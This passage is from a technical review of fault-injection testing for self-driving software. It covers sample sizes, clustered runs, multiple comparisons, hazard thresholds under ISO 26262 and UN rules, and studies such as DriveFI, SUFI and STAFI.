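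| 800 GPU faults in one freeway scenario | 0.37% |
| 2,400 GPU faults in all three | 0.12% |
| 5,000 random faults of all kinds | 0.06% |

The last limit applies to the mixture of faults that Jha and colleagues injected, and one kind of fault could be more dangerous than the mixture as a whole. The limits are consistent with DiverseAV's 2 accidents in 1,500 runs, because a true accident rate of 0.05% would fit both experiments.

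There is much less evidence about particular kinds of error. Only about 46 of the 2,400 GPU faults corrupted the commands to the actuators. None of these caused a hazard, but the upper limit on the hazard rate for such errors is 6.3%, so the results don't show that the car almost always recovers from them.

These rates assume that a fault has occurred. *Towards Accurate Estimation of Error Sensitivity in Computer Systems* (Ayatolahi, 2021) studies such probabilities for bit flips. A tester must multiply these rates by how often faults occur to estimate danger on the road. Suppose a processor suffers one relevant bit flip every 10,000 hours. An upper limit of 0.12% then means at most one hazard in about 8 million hours, provided the simulated scenarios represent ordinary driving.

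### How many faults to inject

Leveugle and colleagues published a widely used sample-size formula in 2009, in *Statistical Fault Injection*:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

$N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ is the acceptable margin of error, and $t$ depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%, 2.58 for 99%). $p$ is the expected share of harmful faults. A tester who can't estimate it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. If $N$ is very large, the formula reduces to $t^2p(1-p)/e^2$, so with $p = 0.5$, a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence requires 9,604 runs. These would take 33 days at five minutes each, the time DriveFI needed per GPU fault.

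A margin of 1 percentage point is of little use if the hazard rate is about 0.1%. The formula gives about 15,000 runs for estimating such a rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues list the assumptions behind the formula in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*: each trial has two possible outcomes, the trials are independent, their number is fixed, and each has the same probability of failure. The last assumption is a problem when a tester wants to compare parts of a system. Their image classifier had 17,174,144 possible faults in its weights, and the formula required testing only 16,625 of them for a 1% margin of error at 99% confidence. Only 27 of those were in the first layer, far too few to judge that layer.

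Sampling each bit position in each layer separately raised the total to 4,885,760 injections. Ruospo and colleagues cut this to 207,837 by estimating $p$ from how much each flip would change the weight. Rankings of driving modules have the same problem, because a campaign large enough for the whole system may contain very few faults in any one module.

Ordinary confidence intervals also assume that the number of trials was fixed in advance. Kayotee keeps injecting faults until it reaches a required confidence level, but the paper doesn't explain the stopping rule. If a tester checks the results after every batch and stops when they look convincing, the intervals will be too narrow. Sequential methods avoid this by allowing for repeated checks.

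Experiments with larger samples give some reason for caution about the formula's margins. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) found that, for a network with 1.9 million possible faults, a campaign with a 1% margin (about 16,000 injections) gave trustworthy results, but one with a 5% margin did not. *Application-Level Resilience Modeling for HPC Fault Tolerance* (2017) reports a program that gave correct results in 62% of 1,000 injections and in 78% of 6,000. The margin for 1,000 injections is about 3 percentage points, so a 16-point gap is very unlikely if both campaigns were random samples of the same faults. Something else probably differed between them.

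### From targeted faults to an overall rate

In DriveFI, 82% of the selected faults caused hazards, but this isn't the rate for faults in general, because the method selects for dangerous ones. Applying 82% to the example of one bit flip every 10,000 hours would give a badly misleading estimate of one hazard about every 12,000 hours.

A tester can still use targeted faults to estimate an overall rate by weighting each group of faults by its share of the whole. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, apply this idea to bit flips in neural networks. The damage from a flip depends on the value it corrupts, so they divide the values into intervals in which a flip has similar effects. If $W_k$ is the share of values in interval $k$ and $r_k$ is a score from 0 to 1 for its expected risk, the number of injections there is proportional to

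$$W_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

The method assigns more injections to intervals that are common or whose outcome is hard to predict. The overall failure rate is the sum of the intervals' observed failure rates, each multiplied by its weight $W_k$. The method needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier one for the same target accuracy.

The same calculation for DriveFI is incomplete. The 561 selected faults make up 0.19% of the 295,200 possible ones, so their 460 hazards contribute 0.16 percentage points to the overall hazard rate, but the contribution of the other 99.81% is unknown. If a tester injected 300 of those remaining faults at random and saw no hazard, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 1% on their hazard rate, and the overall rate would be between about 0.16% and 1.2%. That rate would still weight all 41 fault types equally, although real hardware won't produce them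 equally often.

This also allows a rough check on DriveFI's random faults, which caused no hazards in Jha and colleagues' tests. If at least one single-scene fault in 640 is dangerous, 20 to 50 runs of each of the 41 fault types in each of the three urban scenarios should have caused about 4 to 10 hazards, and the chance of seeing none is 2% or less. If the 20 to 50 runs of each type were spread over all three scenarios, the expected number falls to between 1 and 3, and seeing none is much less surprising. Without the run counts, it's impossible to tell whether the two results conflict.

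### Repeated runs in a few scenarios

Twenty runs of one scenario give less information about driving in general than 20 runs in different scenarios. Zhao and colleagues tested five kinds of fault in four scenarios and repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 400 runs. The ego vehicle broke the safe following distance in 42.25% of them. If all 400 runs were independent, the 95% interval for this rate would be 37% to 47%.

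Runs of the same combination probably have similar outcomes. If $k$ is the number of runs in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs in the same group, $n$ runs are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho$ = 0.5, Zhao and colleagues' 400 runs are worth 38, and the interval widens to 27% to 58%. The correlation here is an invented value, but testers can estimate it from their own runs.

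DriveFI's 82% has the same problem, because its 561 faults were concentrated in 68 scenes. Faults in the same scene share the same pedestrian and distance.

For a fixed number of runs, using more scenarios with fewer repeats usually gives a better estimate. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) repeated each of 36 combinations of fault, starting position and scenario 10 times, for 360 runs. The 36 combinations are a modest improvement on 20, though the number of scenarios rose only from four to six.

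A bootstrap can account for clustering by resampling whole scenarios instead of single runs. Four scenarios give only 35 distinct resamples, so the interval is unreliable and it is better to report each scenario separately. Yuan and Kurdahi did this for three scenarios. Lost camera frames harmed overtaking more than following, and an average would have hidden the size of that difference.

### Testing many campaigns at once

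DriveFI had 84 software-fault campaigns in each scenario and two distances to compare, which makes 168 tests per scenario. At the 5% level, about eight of these would be significant by chance even if all the faults were harmless.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.0003. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but it can miss real effects. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer. A tester looking for faults to investigate further may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by setting a less strict limit when many p-values are small.

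Testing many runs individually is harder. Compared with 50 golden runs, an injected run can't have a p-value below 1/51, however small its closest-approach distance. With 800 injected runs and a false discovery rate of 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag none of them unless at least 314 came closer than every golden run. Detecting one abnormal run among 800 would require about 16,000 golden runs. Counting runs that cross a fixed safety limit is therefore more practical for rare events.

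### Crashed runs

If the driving software crashes, the run may have no usable closest-approach distance, and dropping such runs can hide the most serious faults. In DriveFI, about 176 of the 2,400 GPU faults made the software crash or hang (61% and 39% of the 176, respectively). Jha and colleagues expect a backup system to take over in these cases, but they didn't simulate one.

The hazard rate in these experiments ranges from zero, if the backup always works, to 7.35%, if it never works and every loss of control is dangerous. That range is far wider than the statistical uncertainty, since the other 2,224 runs alone would give an upper limit of 0.13%. Testers should report crashes as a separate outcome and give the hazard rate under both assumptions.

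Crashes of the simulator software are different because they wouldn't happen on the road. Leaving out those runs is reasonable if the crashes are equally common with and without the fault. Testers can show whether they are by publishing the number of discarded runs for each campaign.

### A large study of false perceptions

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, used far more runs than most fault-injection studies. In their simulation, the ego vehicle crosses a one-way street on which five other vehicles have the right of way, and a simple controller looks for a gap in the traffic. The injector alters the vehicle positions that perception passes to the controller, producing what the researchers call hallucinations.

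The experiments covered 20 configurations of six hallucination types, each tested at five probabilities from 1% to 50% and with two kinds of persistence, for a total of 200 conditions with about 50 runs each. An intermittent hallucination has a new chance of appearing in every computing cycle (about 14.5 milliseconds). A permanent one has a single chance at the start of the run and, if it appears, lasts until the end. The final data contain 9,661 injected runs and 8,695 baseline runs, all with the same model of ordinary sensor error.

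Nascimento and colleagues used logistic regression for collisions, linear regression for the smallest distance to a crossing vehicle, and analysis of variance for the overall effect of each factor. They set the significance level at 5%. The odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high with the injector on. The published coefficients imply that the collision rate rose from about 1.3% to 3.9%. The average smallest distance fell from 8.62 m to 7.02 m.

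| Hallucination | Odds of a collision, relative to baseline | Change in smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | −1.85 m |
| Wrong angle | 2.52 | −1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | −1.60 m |
| Delay | 1.81 | −1.11 m |
| Wrong distance | 1.46 (not significant) | −1.52 m |

The distance results have a serious problem. Averaged over the five probabilities, a "permanent" hallucination appeared in only about 18% of the runs assigned to it. The other 82% had no hallucination, yet the average distance over all the assigned runs was 1.73 m below the baseline. If the 82% had matched the baseline, the remaining runs would have had to average 9.5 m below it, which is impossible because the baseline average was 8.62 m and a distance can't be negative.

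Something other than the hallucinations must therefore have reduced the distance. The injector was switched off in the baseline runs, so the computing time it added to the other runs could be responsible, as could some other difference between the two batches. The reduction was also similar at hallucination probabilities of 1% (1.62 m) and 50% (1.77 m). The overall reduction of 1.60 m is probably mostly an artefact.

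The collision results are more convincing. The odds of a collision were 0.64 times the baseline at a probability of 1%, equal to it at 5%, and 2.36, 3.47 and 8.53 times the baseline at 10%, 25% and 50%. Hallucinations would produce this pattern if they caused the collisions. The pattern also holds among the injected runs alone, where the injector was always on.

The analysis of variance counts the baseline as a category of each factor, so a factor can test as significant merely because results differ between runs with the injector on and off. Every factor appears to explain 28% or 29% of the variation in distance, but after allowing for the on/off difference, the type of hallucination explains only about 1.4% of what remains.

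The regressions also contain 68 comparisons with the baseline, and Nascimento and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the p-values are below 0.001, but the evidence for two of the more surprising findings is weaker. The higher collision odds from delays have a p-value of 0.012. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle seemed to make collisions less likely, with a p-value of 0.014, but this is based on about three collisions in nearly 1,000 runs. All 18,356 runs took place at one intersection, so even this many runs give little evidence of how the results would change elsewhere.

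Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often each fault was activated. That record would also provide a better baseline. In nearly 4,000 of the runs assigned a permanent hallucination, the injector was on but no hallucination appeared. Comparing these runs with those in which a hallucination did appear would separate the effect of the hallucination from that of the injector.

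## When a metric value counts as a hazard

Statistics can show that a fault changed how a car drives, but not whether the change was dangerous. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a van at 20 m/s, and its smallest gap in 50 golden runs is 15.2 m. A gap of 14 m after a fault is an abnormal value because it falls outside the golden range, but it barely changes the risk. A gap of 0.8 m at that speed is a hazard because even moderate braking by the van could cause a crash. A gap of zero is a collision, which results in harm if somebody gets hurt.

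A hazard doesn't always lead to a collision, and a collision at 1 m/s will probably hurt nobody. Hard braking can cause harm without a collision by throwing a standing bus passenger to the floor. Driving that matches the golden run can also be dangerous, since even golden runs can end in collisions.

### Kayotee's chain of outcomes

Jha and colleagues arranged the possible outcomes of a fault into a chain for Kayotee. The table follows a fault that corrupts the measured distance to a van.

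| Outcome | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activated fault | A monitored value leaves its golden range, or the software crashes or hangs | The measured distance jumps from 40 m to 80 m |
| Silent data corruption | A monitored software variable changes without a crash or hang | The planner receives the wrong distance |
| Actuation error | The commands to the steering, throttle or brakes change | The car brakes too gently |
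| Safety-envelope breach | The distance to the predicted collision is shorter than the stopping distance | The car can no longer stop in time |
| Accident | The car hits something | The car hits the van |

An actuation error can also cause a traffic violation, with or without a safety-envelope breach.

The chain helps testers see where faults stop propagating. Some of DriveFI's GPU faults, for example, caused an actuation error but no hazard. Accidents can also happen outside the chain. If a fault makes the ego vehicle brake hard on a clear road, the car behind can run into it even though the ego vehicle always had room to stop. A software hang can also cause an accident if no backup takes over, although the chain continues only from silent data corruption.

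### Hazardous events in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, separates a hazard from the situation in which it occurs. A hazardous event is the combination of the two. Drifting 0.9 m out of position is the same hazard on an empty road as in front of an oncoming lorry, but these are two hazardous events with very different consequences. Engineers rate each event on three scales:

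- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt, from no injuries to fatal ones.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in that situation. E4 covers everyday situations.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how likely the driver or other people involved are to avoid the harm. C3 means that this is difficult or impossible.

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which runs from A to D and sets how strict the development process must be. The ratings don't include the probability of the fault. Engineers assume the malfunction has happened, as testers do in a fault-injection run.

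Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues (2017), in *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, rated a steering malfunction on a curve at a city intersection. They chose severity S2 because they put the chance of an accident with severe injuries to a pedestrian or cyclist above 10%, and exposure E4 because the manoeuvre is very common. With these ratings, the integrity level is A if controllability is C1, B if it is C2 and C if it is C3.

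Controllability is the hardest of the three to rate for a self-driving car. Juez Uriagereka and colleagues assumed that a driver could take over in about 1 second, an average they took from road-test reports. They argue that if nobody is ready to take over, controllability has to mean the vehicle's own ability to react in time.

Closest-approach distance and lane deviation can show that a hazard occurred, but they don't give its severity, exposure or controllability rating. Severity depends on the impact speed and on who gets hit, exposure depends on how people use the car, and controllability depends on how others respond.

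### Where to set the limit

DriveFI's limit of 1.0 m for min-CIPO is a fixed distance. It is easy to apply and makes campaigns comparable, but it ignores speed.

DriveFI's limit for max-LK is 0.80 m, which is half the difference between the width of a 3.5 m lane and that of a 1.9 m car. Juez Uriagereka and colleagues used the same formula for a 1.19 m wide car in a 2.5 m lane and got 0.655 m.

In Kayotee, Jha and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 m from the lane centre. In a 3.5 m lane, a 1.9 m wide car that deviates this far counts as a hazard while its side is still 0.30 m from the line. The threshold is too late for a 2.55 m wide truck, which reaches the line at 0.475 m.

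A tester can also derive a limit from golden runs, using either the range of values in those runs or a multiple of the fault-free value, as Hegde and colleagues did with a factor of 1.5. Such limits are good for detecting that a fault had an effect, but they are tighter when the fault-free drive is smoother, so smaller disturbances exceed them.

Limits can also come from regulations. The UN's rules for automated lane keeping forbid unintended crossing of lane markings, measured from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the marking. Suppose the outer edges of the tyres are 1.80 m apart, the markings are 0.15 m wide, and the lane measures 3.5 m between the middles of its markings. The tyre then reaches the limit when the vehicle is 0.925 m from the lane centre.

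The choice matters for Apollo, whose largest lane deviation under random faults lasting 10 to 100 scenes was 0.70 m:

| Limit | Value | Does 0.70 m exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation in the golden runs | 0.34 m | Yes |
| Kayotee's fixed offset | 0.50 m | Yes |
| DriveFI's lane geometry | 0.80 m | No |
| UN rule, with the dimensions above | 0.925 m | No |

Long random faults therefore caused no hazards under DriveFI's limit, but they did under Kayotee's. The second result depends on how one reads the Kayotee paper's definition of a breach, which is a *change* of more than 0.5 m in the distance from the lane centre. If that means a change from normal driving, the breach would begin at about 0.81 m for Apollo, whose median golden max-LK was 0.31 m, and 0.70 m would be acceptable.

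The DriveFI paper gives only the worst value for these runs, so readers can't count how many exceeded 0.5 m. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing every run's value, or at least the number of runs above each of several limits.

### SUFI's braking classes

In their SUFI experiments with simulated traffic, Maleki and Sangchoolie set limits on braking instead of distance. They took the hardest braking by any vehicle in each run and sorted the runs into five classes:

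| Class | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Non-effective | The fault changed no vehicle's behaviour |
| Negligible | Behaviour changed, but braking stayed at or below 0.78 m/s² |
| Benign | Braking above 0.78 and up to 5.0 m/s² |
| Severe | Braking above 5.0 and up to 8.0 m/s², including runs with collisions |
| Crash | The simulator software crashed |

The lowest boundary, 0.78 m/s², is the hardest braking in the golden run during the fault-injection period. The other two are general figures for the hardest comfortable braking and the hardest emergency braking. A busier scenario with harder braking in its golden run would therefore raise the lowest boundary, and a run with braking of 1.5 m/s² could move from benign to negligible without being any safer.

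The next table gives the results for parameters that stuck at a wrong value until the end of the run. None of these runs crashed the simulator.

| Corrupted parameter | Non-effective | Negligible | Benign | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagerness to change lanes | 9 | 597 | 98 | 1,296 |
| Willingness to overtake on the right | 0 | 25 | 1,975 | 0 |
| Reaction time | 0 | 282 | 572 | 146 |
| Error in estimated gap and speed | 0 | 0 | 1,998 | 2 |

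In these runs, the ego vehicle would change lanes to help other drivers. When Maleki and Sangchoolie switched this feature off, the results for the last parameter reversed, with 20 benign runs and 1,980 severe ones. These counts don't show how much safety was lost, because they would be the same whether peak braking rose from 4.9 to 5.1 m/s² or from 2 to 8 m/s².

Maleki and Sangchoolie conclude that the duration of a fault hardly affects the number of severe outcomes, except for reaction time. This holds for lane-change eagerness, where faults lasting a single time step caused 1,297 severe runs, probably because one step is enough to start a lane change. But when the cooperative feature was off, single-step errors in the estimated gap and speed caused no severe runs, while longer errors caused 1,980.

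They put collisions in the same class as hard braking because they consider any emergency braking severe and because every collision they observed began with it. The first reason makes sense in a search for weaknesses, since a chance difference of a metre or two may decide whether a hard stop ends in a collision. But a driver who brakes at 5.1 m/s² and stops safely counts the same as one who crashes, so the 1,296 severe runs could include hundreds of collisions or almost none. Counting collisions separately as well would have shown how many there were.

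The second reason may not apply to other systems. If a fault hides a van from the ego vehicle's perception, the ego vehicle may hit the van without braking. The run would count as negligible if it were classified by braking alone.

SUFI also provides a rough test of controllability, because it showed that the outcome of a risky lane change depended heavily on whether the driver behind could respond. Faults in lane-change eagerness injected during the first 3 seconds of the injection period caused no severe outcomes on their own. Maleki and Sangchoolie then added a fault in the reaction time of either the ego vehicle or the follower in the next lane. When both faults were injected at the same moment, 5,100 of 17,500 runs were severe if the ego vehicle reacted late, and 10,500 if the follower did. When the follower's fault came 7 seconds after the first, no runs were severe.

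### From a deviation limit to a time limit

The fault-tolerant time interval is how long a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs, so a backup system must act within it. For a steering fault, a limit on lane deviation determines this interval.

Suppose a fault makes the car drift sideways at a constant speed $u$ = 0.5 m/s, starting 0.30 m from the lane centre. With a limit of 0.80 m, the interval is

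$$T = \frac{e_{\max}-e_0}{u} = \frac{0.80-0.30}{0.5} = 1.0\ \text{s}$$

where $e_{\max}$ is the limit and $e_0$ the starting offset. With Kayotee's 0.5 m limit, it would be only 0.4 s. This is the same calculation as time to line crossing, except that the clock starts when the fault does.

The backup has to act before the interval ends because the car can't stop drifting instantly. If the backup steers back with a sideways acceleration $a$ = 1 m/s², the car moves another $u^2/(2a)$ = 0.125 m outwards first. The correction must therefore begin within

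$$T_{\text{react}} = T - \frac{u}{2a} = 1.0 - 0.25 = 0.75\ \text{s}$$

The car then reaches exactly 0.80 m before it starts to return. Within the 0.75 s, the car has to detect the fault, switch to the backup and send the new command.

In 2017, Juez, Amparan and colleagues estimated such times by simulation in *Early Safety Assessment of Automotive Systems Using Sabotage Simulation-Based Fault Injection Framework*. Their tool, Sabotage, adds blocks called saboteurs to a model of the driving software. A saboteur can freeze a signal, delay it or replace it with a wrong value. In their case study, a car followed its lane around a curve at a city intersection at up to 45 km/h. They injected faults of different durations at many points on the curve and compared the results with a golden run. A run failed if the car's sideways error reached 0.8 m, a limit they calculated from the widths of the lane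 and the car.

The same group published a second set of results in *Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicle Functions by Simulation-based Fault Injection* (Juez, Amparan and colleagues, 2017). Each cell gives the longest time the fault may last before the system deals with it, followed by the fault-tolerant time interval.

| Function | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 70 ms, 196 ms | 70 ms, 196 ms |
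| Trajectory controller | 114 ms, 250 ms | 240 ms, 400 ms |
| Behavioural planner | 123 ms, 327 ms | 155 ms, 327 ms |

For the trajectory controller, the second paper divides the 400 ms into 240 ms to detect the fault and react, and 160 ms to bring the car back under control. The first paper's interval is 150 ms shorter. Different kinds of injected fault could explain the difference, which neither paper discusses.

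Juez and colleagues conclude from these times that the steering needs a redundant backup. For the other two functions, they conclude that it may be enough to continue with reduced performance and return control to the driver. That works only if the reduced system can keep the car in its lane until the driver takes over. A driver who needs about 1 second to take over can't prevent a lane departure that happens after 250 or 327 ms.

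The intervals themselves look too short for a limit of 0.8 m. To move 0.8 m sideways in 196 ms from the correct path, a car would need a sideways acceleration of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.8}{0.196^2} \approx 42\ \text{m/s}^2$$

This is more than four times the acceleration of gravity, and ordinary tyres can produce about one. Either the car was already far off its path in the curve, or something else ended the interval. The second paper also counts steering saturation, when the steering reaches its maximum, as a loss of control, which could happen long before the car leaves its lane. It identifies the car as a Renault Twizy but uses a width of 1.9 m. With the 1.19 m that Juez Uriagereka and colleagues give for their urban vehicle, the limit in a 3.5 m lane would be 1.155 m and the intervals would probably be longer.

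The results of Juez Uriagereka and colleagues are more physically plausible. With the 0.655 m limit, their worst-case intervals were 625 ms for faults in the satellite positioning signal and 645 ms for steering faults. Reaching the limit in 625 ms requires a sideways acceleration of about 3.4 m/s², which is realistic for a car that goes straight on in a bend. They also found that the car could tolerate a complete loss of positioning for 177 ms, in which it travels 2.2 m at 45 km/h.

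Testers can convert a distance limit into a time limit in the same way. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a van 16 m ahead at the same speed, a throttle fault adds 1 m/s² of acceleration, and the ego vehicle then brakes at 2 m/s² until the speeds match again. A fault lasting $t$ seconds shrinks the gap by $0.75t^2$ metres, so it can last about 4.5 s before the gap falls to 1.0 m. Each time limit applies only to the speed, road and starting gap used to calculate it, so testers have to repeat the calculation for the most demanding situations the car will meet.

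### Limits in official rules

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains several numerical limits. Authorities use it to approve automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Up to 60 km/h, the system must adjust its speed to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle in front, which for cars is:

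| Speed | Minimum time gap | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.0 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m |

The required distance is at least 2 m whenever the car is moving, which is twice DriveFI's hazard limit. A gap of 16 m, the median of the smallest gaps in DriveAV's golden runs, would be enough only up to about 41 km/h. Above 60 km/h, national rules apply.

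These distances describe normal driving, so a shorter gap isn't necessarily a hazard. If another car cuts in, for example, the system may restore the distance gradually instead of braking harshly. The regulation uses the term "imminent collision risk" only for situations in which braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision. SUFI's boundary for severe outcomes is also 5 m/s², but it applies to the braking that took place. For fault injection, required braking is the safer measure because it also covers a car that should have braked but didn't.

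For a cut-in by a slower car, the regulation also specifies when the system must avoid a collision. It must do so if the time to collision at the moment of intrusion is greater than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. The first term corresponds to braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the result is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. If the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand, a collision after a cut-in at 15 m breaks this rule, while one after a cut-in at 8 m doesn't. A tester could use the rule to separate collisions that a working system should have prevented from those it might not have been able to avoid.

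During a regular lane change, the system must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 m/s². Some of SUFI's "benign" runs may therefore have broken a limit that regulators set for ordinary driving. A later amendment, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), restricts such lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

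Rules for fully automated vehicles set fewer numerical limits of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles such as driverless shuttles and automated valet parking. Its original text requires vehicles to keep "appropriate distances" from other road users but gives no figure. For vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, it generally limits combined braking and cornering to 2.4 m/s², though emergencies may justify more. A fault that makes a bus with standing passengers brake at 4 m/s² on an empty road could therefore matter even if closest-approach distance and lane deviation are normal. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026.

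The 2022 text makes the manufacturer responsible for setting acceptance criteria. It defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar service, and a golden run can't provide that comparison.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts this with a single performance threshold. The evidence must include virtual, track and road tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), and manufacturers must keep monitoring the vehicles after they go on sale.

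Fault-injection results can form part of such a safety case, but a manufacturer can't justify a 1.0 m or 0.80 m limit just by citing these rules. It has to explain why the limit suits the vehicle, the road and the speed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the accompanying guidance contains thresholds for "critical occurrences", but these determine which events manufacturers have to report once the vehicles are in use.

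## How well the metrics predict collisions

Closest-approach distance and lane deviation can predict collisions in two ways. Within a run, a small gap or a lane departure may come shortly before a collision. Across many runs, frequent near misses, such as a smallest gap of 0.4 m without a collision, may mean that collisions will follow if the car keeps driving. Fault-injection experiments mostly test the first kind of prediction, while traffic researchers have studied the second for decades.

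### From changed outputs to hazards

In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh corrupted the radar, camera, speed and steering data of an early version of OpenPilot. In five scenarios, the ego vehicle started at 60 mph behind another vehicle. They planned 5,640 faults, each set to trigger in a risky situation, such as closing in on the vehicle ahead with a short headway time. Of these faults, 3,678 became active.

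Rubaiyat and colleagues found that 99.4% of active faults changed the steering, throttle or brake commands, but only 35.8% (1,316) led to a hazard. The hazards were following too closely, stopping for no reason and leaving the lane. Counting changed commands would therefore have overstated the number of hazards almost threefold.

Whether a fault caused a hazard depended far more on which signal it corrupted than on whether it changed the commands. Of 540 faults in the lane positions reported by the vision software, 539 caused a hazard. None of the 557 faults in the camera's estimate of the distance ahead did, because OpenPilot relied mainly on radar for that distance. Nearly all the faults in both groups must have changed the commands, since only 22 active faults of any kind left them unchanged.

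OpenPilot also has alarms that signal the driver to take over. It raised one in 914 of the 1,316 hazardous runs and in 656 runs without a hazard, so it missed 31% of the hazards, and 42% of its alarms were false. These results are historical, since the software is eight years old. Its camera images were recorded frames that the simulator shifted sideways to imitate steering. The totals also count hazards rather than collisions, so they do not show how many of the 1,316 runs would have hurt anybody.

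### Hazards and accidents in STAFI

Zhao and colleagues counted hazards and accidents separately in their 2026 experiments with bit flips in OpenPilot's neural network. Their tool, STAFI, works in three steps:

1. It scores each weight by $(g\,w)^2$, where $w$ is the weight and $g$ measures how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in it. It keeps the 100 weights with the highest scores.
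2. It tries flipping bits in those weights and keeps the flip that moves the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction: forwards for an acceleration fault, or sideways for a steering fault. It then repeats the search for a second bit.
3. It waits for a risky moment in the simulated drive before switching to the damaged network. For an acceleration fault, this is a short headway time with the gap closing. For a steering fault, it is driving close to the lane line on that side.

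The ego vehicle began each run at 35 mph, 50 m behind another vehicle. Each run used one of four scenarios: the ego vehicle followed a curve, the vehicle ahead slowed to 20 mph at an intersection, the vehicle ahead stopped for an obstacle, or a third vehicle cut in. Each method had 400 runs.

| Bits flipped | Moment | Followed too closely | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
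| None (golden runs) | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, in the 20 most important weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Targeted | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Targeted | Risky | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Each run stopped at its first accident, so no run had both kinds of collision and the two counts can be added. With targeted bits and timing, 342 of 400 runs (85.5%) ended in a collision. Most of this effect came from the choice of bits, because the same kind of search with random timing already caused collisions in 80.5% of runs.

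Zhao and colleagues also report that STAFI found 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative. That figure matches the sum of STAFI's two hazard percentages (118.25) divided by the same sum for random bits in the 20 most important weights (4). These sums count a run with both hazards twice, and 1 of the 4 percentage points is the lane-departure rate that the golden runs also had. Comparing accident rates, 85.5% against 3%, avoids both problems and gives a similar ratio of 28.5.

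The results by fault type show how often a hazard came before a collision. Each of the five types had 80 runs:

| Fault type | Followed too closely | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 48 | 26 | 35 | 0 |
| Steer left | 27 | 68 | 10 | 68 |
| Steer right | 12 | 80 | 0 | 70 |
| Accelerate and steer left | 40 | 70 | 33 | 46 |
| Accelerate and steer right | 42 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

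Some runs had both hazards, so these counts give only a range for the number of runs with at least one hazard. If each forward collision followed a distance violation and each side collision followed a lane departure, between 365 and 394 runs had a hazard. The 342 collisions are 87% to 94% of those runs, so for these faults a hazard was a strong sign that a collision would follow.

How often a car that left its lane had a side collision depended on the fault. Of the 80 cars that left their lane after a right-steering fault, 70 hit something at the side, but none of the 26 that did so after an acceleration fault had a side collision. Some of the 26 may have hit the vehicle ahead first, which would have ended the run. A steering fault also keeps pushing the car outwards, while a car that runs wide because it is going too fast can probably steer back.

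Lane departures gave little warning of accidents. Right-steering faults took 1.3 s on average to cause a lane departure and 2.9 s to cause an accident. The gap of about 1.6 s is shorter than the 1.8 s that Rubaiyat and colleagues cite as a driver's average reaction time to a visual warning.

### What STAFI's numbers can support

The golden runs and the runs with random flips both left the lane exactly 1% of the time, so the experiment gives no evidence that random flips cause lane departures. None of these departures ended in a collision, so a tester who used them to predict collisions would have had a false alarm each time. The rate was the same for the other methods that didn't target particular bits. Chance would rarely produce the same count so many times, which suggests a repeatable cause, such as a difficult spot on the curve.

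Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on OpenPilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network that uses lower-precision numbers. They tested only the curve and the slowdown at the intersection, running each 20 times. The targeted flips caused distance violations in 35% of runs, lane departures in 50% and forward collisions in 27.5%, but no side collisions.

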